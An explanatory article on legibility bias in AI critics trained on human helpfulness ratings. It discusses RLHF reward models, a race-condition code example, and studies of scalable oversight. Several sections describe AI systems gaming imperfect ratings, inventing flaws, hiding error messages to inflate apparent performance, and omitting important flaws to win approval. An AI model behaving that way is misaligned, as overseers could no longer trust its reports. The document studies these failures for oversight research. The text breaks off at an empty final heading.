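# Legibility bias in AI critics trained on human-rated helpfulness

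## What an AI critic is, and what it would mean to favour easy flaws

An AI critic is a model, now usually a large language model, that reads a task and an answer to it, then comments on the answer's flaws. The answer may be code, a summary, a proof or a scientific paper, written by a person or another model. For some critics, developers have people score how useful each critique looks, then train the critic to write critiques that score well.

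People can only reward what they recognise as good, so a critic trained on their ratings might learn to report flaws that are easy to recognise and leave out harder ones that matter more. This tendency is called legibility bias. Legibility is how easily a given reader can understand a claimed flaw and check that it is real. Importance is how much fixing the flaw would improve the work, or how much the flaw should change a verdict on it. No published experiment appears to isolate the bias directly. The evidence comes from theory and from studies of related failures, so it matters what would count as a case.

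### Why people use critics

People are bad at checking long or technical work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) pointed out that people usually miss some of the bugs in a large codebase and can miss factual mistakes in a long essay. A model trained on human judgements may therefore learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors the judges keep missing. Critics are meant to help the judges find those errors. In OpenAI's experiment, some writers deliberately put subtle flaws in summaries. Evaluators working alone spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw model-written critiques spotted it 45% of the time.

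The approach assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the original answer, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) stated openly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their example was code, where confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the idea more precise in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A reader may be unable to certify a 50-page proof but still able to check whether a particular step follows from the one before it. They use "witness" to mean proof of an error, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a person can check against a short excerpt. Their verifier has a fixed budget and can rule a witness upheld, rejected or unresolved.

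Marro and colleagues concede that some domains, such as subjective evaluation, lack witnesses of this kind. Ease of checking also varies within a single piece of work. One flaw in a program may take seconds to confirm and another days, so a critic that answers to a person with limited time has a reason to favour the quicker one.

### From an answer to a trained critic

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human ratings. The version for critics runs in this order:

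1. A person or a model produces an answer to some task.
2. The critic writes several critiques of that answer.
3. A rater scores the critiques. The rater is a person, usually working under a time limit, whose scores go into training. The overall score for a critique is its helpfulness rating.
4. Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts what rating a critique would get.
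5. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring critiques become more likely.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, followed essentially this recipe to build CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code.

The list leaves out the reviser, the model or person that changes the work after reading the critique. Because the revision comes after the rating, the rater has to guess how much good the critique would do, and nobody in the loop later checks whether it did any. Lambert (2025) makes the general point in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", and that training can push a model too far towards the proxy.

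### One program, two flaws

A short program shows how the forecast could miss. This function takes money out of an account:

```
def process(account, amount):
    balance = read_balance(account)
    if balance < amount:
        raise InsufficientFunds()
    write_balance(account, balance - amount)
```

The function reads the balance from a database, stops if there is too little money, and otherwise writes the reduced balance back. One flaw is its name, `process`, which could mean almost anything. `withdraw` would be better. The other flaw is a timing error, because nothing in the function stops two withdrawals from the same account from running at the same time.

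The program is a simplified variant of an example in MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In the entry's example, the account holds 100. A request for 80 reads that balance and calculates a new balance of 20, but a busy server delays the write. Meanwhile, a request for 1 also reads 100 and calculates 99. The first request then writes 20, and the second overwrites it with 99. The customer has withdrawn 81, so the account should show 19, but it shows 99. Programmers call this a race condition. On most days the two requests do not overlap, and the function works correctly.

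Suppose a critic writes two one-comment critiques of the function. One is a suggestion to rename `process` to `withdraw`. The other is a warning that two calls can overlap between the read and the write, so that one withdrawal gets lost. A rater has ten minutes, about as long as OpenAI reported people needed to evaluate one summary.

The rater can confirm the naming comment in a few seconds. To check the timing comment, the rater has to understand how two calls could interleave, then find out whether the surrounding program ever handles two requests at once and whether `read_balance` locks the account while it works. The excerpt shows neither. Running the code will probably not help because, as MITRE notes, testing a program from the outside does not detect races with very narrow timing windows. When the ten minutes are up, the rater has a claim that sounds serious and may be false. Critics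 do sometimes make flaws up, so some suspicion is sensible. McAleese and colleagues warned that raters may struggle to validate critiques that contain obscure claims.

Under Marro and colleagues' scheme, the verdict here would be "unresolved" and the case would be excluded from the results. A helpfulness rating has no equivalent option. The CriticGPT form let raters mark themselves unsure about particular questions, such as whether a critique contained a false claim, but the scale for overall quality ran from the worst critique to the best. A rater who is unsure must still give a score, and will most likely give a lower one. A rater who knows concurrent programming would rate the timing comment far higher. What the reward model learns depends on how many such raters there are and how much time they get.

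The reviser may have more time and help than the rater. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber deals with data races, a closely related bug in which two tasks use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Uber's typical developers are not concurrency experts either, and they took 11 days on average to fix a race. But they had a tool that reports where the clashing accesses occur, and a team of specialists to turn to. Developers in that position could use a comment about timing that a rater could not judge.

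This is why the definition of legibility bias has to mention the user. The critic is biased if it reports easy flaws instead of more important ones that the eventual user of the critique could have used. If no user could have understood the timing comment or acted on it, leaving it out does no harm.

Legibility also depends partly on how the critic explains a flaw. A timing comment that walked through the sequence of 100, 80, 1 and 99 would be a witness in Marro's sense, at least for the function as written, and many programmers could follow it within a couple of minutes. Raters who reward that sort of explanation help the critic's users. The incentive becomes a problem when the critic can earn the same score with less effort by criticising the name.

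### Four different failures

Complaints about AI critics tend to run together, and most of them are not about legibility bias.

Legibility bias in the strict sense occurs when the critique recommends the new name but leaves out the timing error. Checking the critique's claims will not expose the omission, because they are all true. To identify the bias, one has to know about the timing error from another source and know that the critic was able to find it. A model too weak to notice the error will produce the same critique, and better raters would not fix that weakness.

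An invented flaw is a claimed problem that does not exist; many papers call it a hallucinated bug. For example, a critic might object that a function lets an account go below zero when the withdrawal exactly equals the balance. This sounds like a familiar comparison error, but such a withdrawal leaves exactly zero. Training on ratings could encourage invention too, if raters accept convincing stories. Unlike a preference for easy flaws, however, invention produces false claims, which a proper check will expose. Guarding against invention can also strengthen the preference for easy flaws, because the more invented flaws raters have met, the less credit they will give to a true claim they cannot confirm.

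A padded critique, by contrast, does report the timing error, which is the important flaw, but adds another page of nitpicks. These are true but trivial complaints, such as that the function lacks a comment or that the error message could be friendlier. They take up the reader's attention, and a hurried reader may never get to the timing error.

The last failure is when a critique scores higher than another with the same content because of its style or length. There is good evidence that people score this way. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 458 reviewers and senior reviewers from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. The researchers lengthened ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's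 abstract. Each participant rated either the original or the longer version of one review. The longer versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated their coverage 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, although it had not changed. People, not AI critics, wrote the original reviews. The trial shows that experienced readers give longer reviews higher scores, which is a separate matter from whether they undervalue flaws that are hard to check.

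A single rating mixes all four qualities. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two nitpicks and no errors. Their raters answered separate questions about missed severe problems, nitpicks and fake problems, so the qualities could be evaluated separately, but the reward model learned to predict the overall judgement.

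### Scoring the qualities apart

Using one broad score is common elsewhere. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) observes that evaluations of AI reviewers often measure fluency or general helpfulness rather than whether the system finds and prioritises the problems that matter scientifically. Better evaluation is possible, but it takes work.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where no answer key exists. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales:

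- Centrality is how much the original text would suffer if the claims under attack turned out to be false.
- Strength is how far the critique actually refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the share of the critique that contributes nothing to its case.
- The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, errors, clarity and waste.

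A further scale records whether the critique sticks to a single issue.

One text in the dataset defends approval voting, a system in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. It praises the system's simplicity, its resistance to vote splitting and the wider field of candidates it encourages, and it also claims that voters can express their preferences honestly without resorting to strategy. The critique goes after that last claim. Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C, so the most honest vote would seem to be one for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone. She has to think strategically after all. Four experts rated the critique, and the "product" column multiplies their first two scores:

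| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Correctness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| LF | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| CN | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| CO | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The critique is about as true and clear as a critique can be, and all four gave it zero for dead weight. It still scores roughly 0.3 because it damages only one of several advantages and leaves most of the case for approval voting intact. A rater who judged only clarity and correctness would have given it nearly full marks. The naming comment on the withdrawal function would show the same pattern in a more extreme form, since a nitpick can explicitly have perfect correctness under the rubric.

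Scoring centrality and strength separately still requires judgement. EC and LF give quite different scores on the two scales, but the products of their scores are almost the same. Cooper and colleagues found the ambiguity over how to divide credit between the scales so widespread that they stopped trying to settle disagreements about either score alone. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the dataset depends heavily on one person's judgement.

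The measure of how closely a model's ratings match a human's has a separate rule for unclear critiques. If the human rated clarity below 0.5, the measure compares only clarity and the overall score, weighted equally. Otherwise, the overall score gets half the weight, the product of strength and centrality gets a fifth, and the remaining scales share the rest. The reason for the rule is that a rater's view of a critique's correctness or strength is unlikely to mean much if the rater can't tell what the critique is saying. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings has no such rule unless its developers add one.

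Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, separated the qualities differently. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature and its sister journals, or just under ten minutes per criticism. They first marked each criticism correct or incorrect. They graded significance only for correct criticisms, and judged whether the evidence was sufficient only for those of at least marginal significance. This procedure identifies true but trivial criticisms very well, but it is less reliable for real flaws that are hard to confirm, because an expert who wrongly marks one incorrect never records how much it would have mattered.

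Neither scheme measures legibility. The clarity scale of Cooper and colleagues comes closest in name, but a dense, rigorous proof would generally get full marks on it, however long a reader needed to work through it. The timing comment would score well on clarity for the same reason, even though the rater with ten minutes could not confirm the flaw. Measuring legibility would require different data, such as how long a particular kind of reader takes to confirm the flaw, or how many such readers confirm it before time runs out.

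## Theory: when rewarding approval selects easy flaws

A simple calculation shows when the ten-minute rater's scores would favour the naming comment over the timing comment. Each flaw has an importance, v, and a legibility, p, which here means the chance that the rater can confirm the flaw in the time available. If the rater credits a confirmed flaw with its full importance and an unconfirmed one with nothing, the critic's expected approval for reporting a flaw is p × v.

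Suppose the poor function name has v = 2 and p = 0.95, and the timing error has v = 10 and p = 0.15. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for real raters. The average reward is 1.9 for the naming comment and 1.5 for the timing comment, so pointing out the minor flaw is rewarded more even though the timing error matters five times as much.

The two comments would tie if raters could confirm the timing error 19% of the time instead of 15%. A specialist in concurrent programming might confirm it 80% of the time, in which case one specialist among every sixteen raters would be enough for the comment about the timing error to win.

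Raters also tend to mark down claims they cannot confirm. If they subtract 1 for each such claim, the naming comment earns 1.85 and the timing comment earns 0.65. For the two to earn the same, raters would have to confirm the timing error about 26% of the time, which would require roughly one rater in six to be a specialist.

The same trade-off exists outside code. Cooper and colleagues discuss two objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good. One is that consequences are not all that matters morally, as thought experiments about sacrificing one person to save several suggest. The other is that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of good. Cooper and colleagues consider the first objection more central, but it always relies on intuition, whereas the second is easy to make very solid. A rater who rewards solidity will therefore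 see more objections about infinite amounts of good.

So far the critic has had to choose one comment. If it has room for both, their combined approval is 3.4, or 2.5 with the penalty for an unconfirmed claim, and either total is higher than the approval for the naming comment alone. The critic would do better to leave out the timing error only if that penalty exceeded about 1.76 or if room were scarce. Room is often scarce, because raters have limited time, developers may discourage long critiques, and a critic has limited computation for finding flaws. The approval model is therefore more plausible for short critiques, and for what a critic learns to look for, than for critiques of unlimited length.

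### How training enlarges a small difference

A gap of 0.4 between two comments sounds minor, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. Developers usually train a system to raise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each critique by e^(approval/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For any two critiques, that means:

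new odds = starting odds × e^(difference in approval / β)

With β at 0.2 and equal starting odds, the gap of 0.4 makes the critic e², or about 7.4, times as likely to report the name as to report the timing error. The penalty for unconfirmed claims widens the gap to 1.2, which raises the ratio to e⁶, or about 400.

Starting odds matter as well. A critic that began by reporting the timing error eight times as often as the name would still report it slightly more often after the milder version of this training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system that produces a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% and a poor one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks informative on typical outputs because it ranks the good answer above the middling one,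 yet maximising it selects the poor answer. According to the odds formula, β has to fall to about 0.006 before the poor answer is as likely as the good one. Nitpicks are probably common in a critic's output from the start, so far less pressure (a higher β) would make them dominate.

### Is legibility just part of usefulness?

The most serious objection is that none of this is a bias. A critique is meant to help its reader, and a reader who cannot check a warning cannot act on it. On this view, legibility is part of usefulness, p × v is the right measure, and the critic that reports the name has chosen well.

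The objection holds if the rater and the user have the same abilities. A user who could confirm the timing error only 15% of the time would get 1.5 from the warning and 1.9 from the naming comment. Preferring the naming comment is a bias only if the eventual user can confirm more than the rater could, as an expert or a developer with a race detector might. If such a user can confirm the timing error 80% of the time, the warning is worth 8, while the naming comment can never be worth more than 2. Anyone who could confirm the timing error more than about one time in five would benefit more from the warning.

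This calculation assumes the warning is true. If only one in four of the critic's timing warnings described a real error, their average value to the expert would fall to 2, barely more than the naming comment's, and the expert would also lose time on the false ones. On the other hand, the calculation assigns no value to a warning the user cannot confirm, even though some users would sensibly add a lock just in case. Which correction is larger depends on the critic and the user.

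Leaving out a flaw is not legibility bias if no user is better placed to judge it. Saunders and colleagues concede that some tasks may have no form of assistance that is easier to judge than the task itself. For example, a question about how to solve climate change may lead to complicated economic questions, which may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

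Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would do less harm.

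In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants a worker to divide effort among several tasks but sees only noisy measures of performance. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. In the version relevant here, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so more work on one task makes additional work on the others more burdensome. A worker will split effort between two tasks only if the last hour on each brings the same reward. If the employer cannot measure one task at all, that task earns no bonus, so the other must earn none either if the worker is to do both.

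Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless if it has none of the unmeasured qualities, and that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. Under those assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from the qualities the homeowner can't measure.

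A helpfulness rating resembles a bonus for flaws that raters can confirm. The comparison depends on the critic having limited space or computation, so that looking for one kind of flaw leaves less for another. It weakens if looking for one kind also helps the critic find the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom found a stronger case for rewarding the measurable task when work on it makes the other task easier. For example, a critic that has to trace what `process` does before it can suggest a better name has already done part of the work of finding the race condition.

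The fixed-fee result doesn't transfer directly, because raters can confirm some timing errors and a critic has no wage. The nearest equivalent to a fixed fee would be training the critic only to imitate good human critiques, with no reward for ratings. It would then report timing errors about as often as those critiques do, to the extent that it could find them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the same theory to trained AI systems. They assume that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, that the system's resources are finite, and that its behaviour responds to the evaluation. For each dimension they define a distortion index:

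D = λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

Here w is how much the dimension really matters, r is the weight the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the real objective. A dimension outside the evaluation gets only 1 − λ of its real weight. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts no more effort into such dimensions than it should, and usually less. Much of that result is assumed, since the formula for the system's behaviour already gives unevaluated dimensions less weight.

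The index is still useful for the withdrawal function. If approval is p × v, then r/w is simply p. With λ at 0.8, the index is 0.96 for the name and 0.32 for the timing error. Wang and Huang rank effort by this index, which works only when dimensions are equally important. Multiplying by importance gives effective weights of 1.92 for the name and 3.2 for the timing error. The critic would still favour the timing error, but by less than two to one, even though the timing error is five times as important. The name would overtake it only if λ rose above about 0.95. Ratings can therefore distort a critic's priorities without reversing them, and an experiment designed to detect only reversals could miss much of this distortion.

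### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the system has access to everything relevant but the rater sees only part of it. In this model, the rater forms a belief about the rest, estimates how well each attempt went, and usually prefers the one that seems better. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything. The paper shows that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then rewards whatever looks best to the rater, assuming that the same events always look the same to them.

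Lang and colleagues identify two ways a system can sacrifice real performance to look good. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the work, as when an assistant installing software hides the error messages. Overjustification means giving up real value so that the rater will not underestimate the work. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss next steps. They prove that a system that is optimal for the ratings but not in reality must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal system that the ratings do not favour.

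In the approval model, choosing the naming comment over the timing comment is a case of overjustification. The rater values the naming comment at 1.9, its actual value, but values the timing comment at 1.5, though it is worth 8 to the expert user. By choosing the naming comment, the critic avoids an underestimate of 6.5 and gives up 6.1 in real value, without making a false claim. Inventing a flaw that the rater believes would instead be deceptive inflation. The naming comment might also involve some inflation if the rater takes the absence of a worse complaint as a sign that the program is otherwise sound.

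Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the system does. This assumption fits critics poorly, because a critic's entire output is something for the rater to read. A critic can raise p by explaining more clearly, and their analysis leaves out this benign response to ratings.

They also note that the gap between apparent and real performance would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from it. They call this unrealistic, and it is, but a track record would give the rater some of that knowledge. A rater who knew that 80% of a critic's past timing warnings had proved correct could give a new warning credit for 8 without confirming it.

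Another option is to account for the rater's ignorance during training. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four small cases. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four, while the adjusted version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler change for a special case, which is to train the reward model only on what the rater saw. This suits raters who lack access to information but understand whatever they can see. It would help less with the ten-minute rater, who can read the function and still not see how two calls might interleave.

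### Flaws that nobody can point to

The timing error is in a definite place, but in some bad arguments, a critic may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found this problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

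They give a simplified illustration from cryptography. A quick test can show that a certain huge number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater denies this with two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one, because reliably knowing that would be enough to factor the number. In the physics arguments, the dishonest debater similarly kept choosing supporting claims that had about an even chance of being true even if the overall answer was wrong, so after many rounds the error could be almost anywhere.

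The problem arises only if the debaters have limited computation, neither knows where the flaw is, and the argument is too long to search step by step. The honest debater must also have no way to convince the judge that, if the argument had a flaw, someone should be able to show it.

An argument of 30 steps, each with an independent 4% chance of being wrong, has only about a 29% chance of being sound at every step, so it probably fails. A critic that reported this would be making an important point, but a rater who checked any one step would find it sound 96% of the time and have little reason to approve the critique. Under the approval model, the critic would get more reward for correcting a minor slip in one step. It might also learn to invent a flaw by picking a step and declaring it wrong with false confidence.

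This is legibility bias only if somebody could use the vaguer warning. Even with more time, the user may not be able to find the bad step either. But a user can sometimes respond to a doubt without finding the error, for example by asking for a shorter proof or more tests. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) observes that finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. In its version of debate, one side therefore gives probabilities for the other's claims without having to identify the faulty one.

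The bad arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiment came from people who were trying to win. An ordinary long proof or program might have the same structure by accident, but the experiment does not show how often this happens.

### What an experiment should find

If the approval model is roughly right, the bias should grow with optimisation pressure, which rises as β falls. We can see how this affects the user by adding a third possible comment, an invented flaw that earns no approval and is worth nothing. The critic starts with an equal chance of making each comment. The user confirms the timing error 80% of the time and the naming flaw 95% of the time, and unconfirmed claims carry no penalty.

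| β | Odds of name to timing error | Average approval | Average worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.75 | 3.73 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 1.89 | 2.01 |

Light training helps the user because the critic reports the invented flaw less often. Heavier training keeps raising approval, but the critic increasingly reports the name instead of the timing error, and by β = 0.2 the user is worse off than before training.

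Researchers have seen this rise and fall in reward optimisation more generally. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe earlier experiments in which true reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or declined. In their own experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons in place of human judges, and they used these comparisons to train much smaller reward models. They found that the achievable gain depended on the smaller of the permitted KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data allows more optimisation.

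Collecting more ratings should not fix legibility bias. In Aouad and colleagues' setup, the labels either follow the true reward or depart from it at random, so errors tend to average out. In the approval model the error is systematic, so a million raters with ten minutes each would still give the name 1.9 and the timing error 1.5 on average. If far more ratings from the same kind of rater removed the preference for easy flaws, the approval model would be the wrong explanation.

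Optimizing for a faulty score isn't always harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks them correctly. Wahi also reports that a prompt change led a system for identifying defects to adopt an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised its pass rate with that judge from 23.1% to 80.0% without changing its precision. Because style alone can raise a score, a test of legibility bias would have to record which flaws the critic reports at each level of optimization pressure.

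The harm should also grow with the gap in ability between rater and user. Hearing about the name instead of the timing error means a loss of 3.1 for a user who confirms the timing error half the time, and 6.1 for one who confirms it 80% of the time. The critic writes the same thing for both users, because only the rater's ability affects training. An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a critic on the same answers, one with ratings from generalists who have ten minutes and the other with ratings from specialists who have a day, then giving both sets of critiques to the same users.

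Finally, the bias should shrink if someone tells the rater about the real flaw, as developers can when they have planted a bug themselves. If that raised the rater's chance of confirming the timing error to 95%, the approval for reporting it would rise from 1.5 to 9.5, above the 1.9 for the name. This would help only if the critic sometimes reported the error already, because reinforcement learning needs examples to reward. The immediate gain should also be limited to flaws the rater knows about, because the rater still has only ten minutes to find any other subtle error in the same program.

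## Summary critics: flaws that models detect but do not state

The first large study of AI critics, by Saunders and colleagues, provides a baseline for judging how training on approval changes a critic. They trained their models only to imitate people, with no reward for approval, and the critics still left flaws unstated. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the models could detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". A critic that can't articulate a flaw lacks a skill, while one that can but doesn't is closer to legibility bias.

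### Training by imitation

People wrote questions about short stories, Wikipedia pages and news articles, each asking for a summary of one aspect of the text. The answers, up to a paragraph long, became the work to criticise. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on several tasks at once:

- Critiqueability: given a question and an answer, predict whether the answer has any flaws.
- Critique: describe one flaw in the answer.
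- Helpfulness: given a critique as well, predict whether a person would call it valid and helpful.
- Refinement: write a better answer, with or without a critique to work from.

In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom but did not mention that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game. A rater marked the critique helpful, and the refined summary mentioned Minecraft.

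The model learned to predict what people had written or marked for every task. The same model learned all the tasks, so if it was better at spotting flaws than at describing them, the reason can't be that a stronger model did the spotting.

The helpfulness label was yes or no, so any confirmed flaw that the rater considers helpful to point out earns the same credit, which reduces the approval model's p × v to p. If the rater considers a better function name helpful, the naming comment scores 0.95 and the timing comment 0.15. The helpfulness score predicted only the yes-or-no label, although the project also collected information about importance. People who wrote critiques graded them from minor to critical on four levels, each meant to be about twice as severe as the one before, and raters ranked the helpful critiques.

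A random sample from the study shows that raters could find a critique helpful even when it pointed out only a small flaw. A summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights contained the word "principals" where it should have said "principles". All five of the model's distinct critiques were about that word. Raters marked three of them helpful, and the model gave the best-scoring one a 73% chance of being rated helpful. Raters rejected other small complaints, such as one that an answer could be a complete sentence. The sample doesn't show whether the Pompeo summary had a worse flaw that the model could have found.

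### What the critiques added for human readers

In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, with no time limit. Half the time they also saw eight model-written critiques, sorted by helpfulness score. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model itself, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% without the critiques.

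Saunders and colleagues checked whether readers with assistance gave more critiques because they were accepting bad ones. They asked the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries, and so knew which flaw they had hidden, to judge whether readers had found it and whether the readers' other critiques were valid. Assistance helped readers find the hidden flaw and raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed (73% without assistance, 71% with it).

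The largest increase was in minor flaws, though people also found more major and critical ones. This is weak evidence of bias, because minor flaws may simply be the most common kind. The hidden flaws are also a poor test. One misleading summary said that soldiers came to take a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. This is hard to spot in a long text but easy to confirm once a critic points it out, so even a critic with a strong preference for legible flaws would likely report it.

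### Comparing detection with explanation

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generation (writing answers), discrimination (telling good answers from bad) and critique (explaining the difference in a way that a person accepts). They put all three on one scale by using each to choose between answers.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question. The average quality of its answers measures generation.
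2. The model predicts how likely each answer is to have flaws. The experimenters keep the one that looks better, and its quality measures discrimination.
3. The model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The experimenters keep the answer with the less damaging critique, and its quality measures critique.

One measure of quality was how often the chosen answer beat the first of the two, with a tie counting as half a win. Choosing at random gives 50%. A perfect chooser gets 75%, because half the time the first answer is better and ties with itself, and the other half the second answer is better and wins.

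If discrimination beats critique, the model's predictions contain information about quality that its critiques did not get across. This happened with the summaries, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The researchers also tried four artificial tasks in which a program could check every answer and critique:

| Task | What a critique had to do | Which was better |
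|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true/false values must satisfy every clause of a formula | Name a clause that fails | Discrimination |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | Name a wrong digit and correct it | Critique |
| RACE, multiple-choice reading questions | Name a wrong answer and correct it | Critique |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | Name a missing, extra or misplaced word | Critique, according to the appendix |

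The gap between the flaws models detect and the flaws they state may have narrowed with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but on RACE it tended to widen. Overall, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap shrinks as models get larger.

Critique can outperform discrimination because the procedure discards false critiques and gives the discriminator no similar help. For example, a model with no idea whether a sum is right can still guess that a digit is wrong, and the checking program will discard the guess if it is false. Critique had the same advantage on the summaries, where a person did the checking, but it still did worse than discrimination.

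### Why critiques might fall short

Legibility bias would produce this kind of gap between detecting flaws and stating them. Suppose the model has to choose between two versions of the withdrawal function. Both are named `process`, but only one locks the account. A good discriminator prefers the version with the lock. A critic that complains about the name both times gives the person two equally trivial critiques, so the person can only guess which version is better.

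The result would be the same, however, if the critic described the timing error so badly that the person rejected the comment, or if the discriminator never noticed the error and only picked up that the code looked careless. Saunders and colleagues suggest a similar cue for the summaries. The model may have recognised some writers by their style and predicted more criticism of their answers, without detecting any particular flaw.

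The logic puzzle helps separate these explanations. A program checked the critiques, so every failing clause was equally easy to confirm and there was no human reader to please. Models still did better at discrimination than at critique. A gap can therefore appear even when legibility plays no part, perhaps because it is easier to sense that a solution is wrong than to find the clause that fails.

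Part of the gap between critique and discrimination may also come from how it was measured. Each critique was supposed to cover a single issue, but the prediction of flaws covers the whole answer. With one critique each, an answer with six moderate flaws could look no worse than an answer with one. Showing the person eight critiques and counting the most severe one improved the results, so part of the problem was that one attempt often missed the best available criticism. Even then, critique seemed to fall short of discrimination.

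Since the models learned by imitation, reinforcement learning on human approval can't have caused the gap. The critics may still have inherited human preferences, because they imitate people, who can only write down flaws that they have noticed and can explain. But the discriminator learned from much the same material, since an answer counted as flawless if nobody had written a critique of it. A flaw that people always missed would be unmarked in both sets of training data, so it could not easily explain the gap.

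An appendix comes closer to testing the effect of approval. Saunders and colleagues paired honest answers with deliberately misleading ones and had the model pick the honest answer in two ways. The first used the model's direct prediction of flaws. In the second, the model wrote several critiques of each answer, and the highest predicted helpfulness among them counted against that answer. The second method improved with more critiques but levelled off below the first. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness model "may primarily prioritize nit-picky critiques" over severe ones, and they expected that predicting severity would work better.

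This is to be expected if a yes/no label leaves out importance. But the experiment did not measure how hard any flaw was to check, so it is better evidence of a bias toward nitpicks than of one toward legible flaws. The extra selection also helped, up to a point, and did not lead to the decline that the approval model predicts under heavy optimisation.

### Signals without a flaw to name

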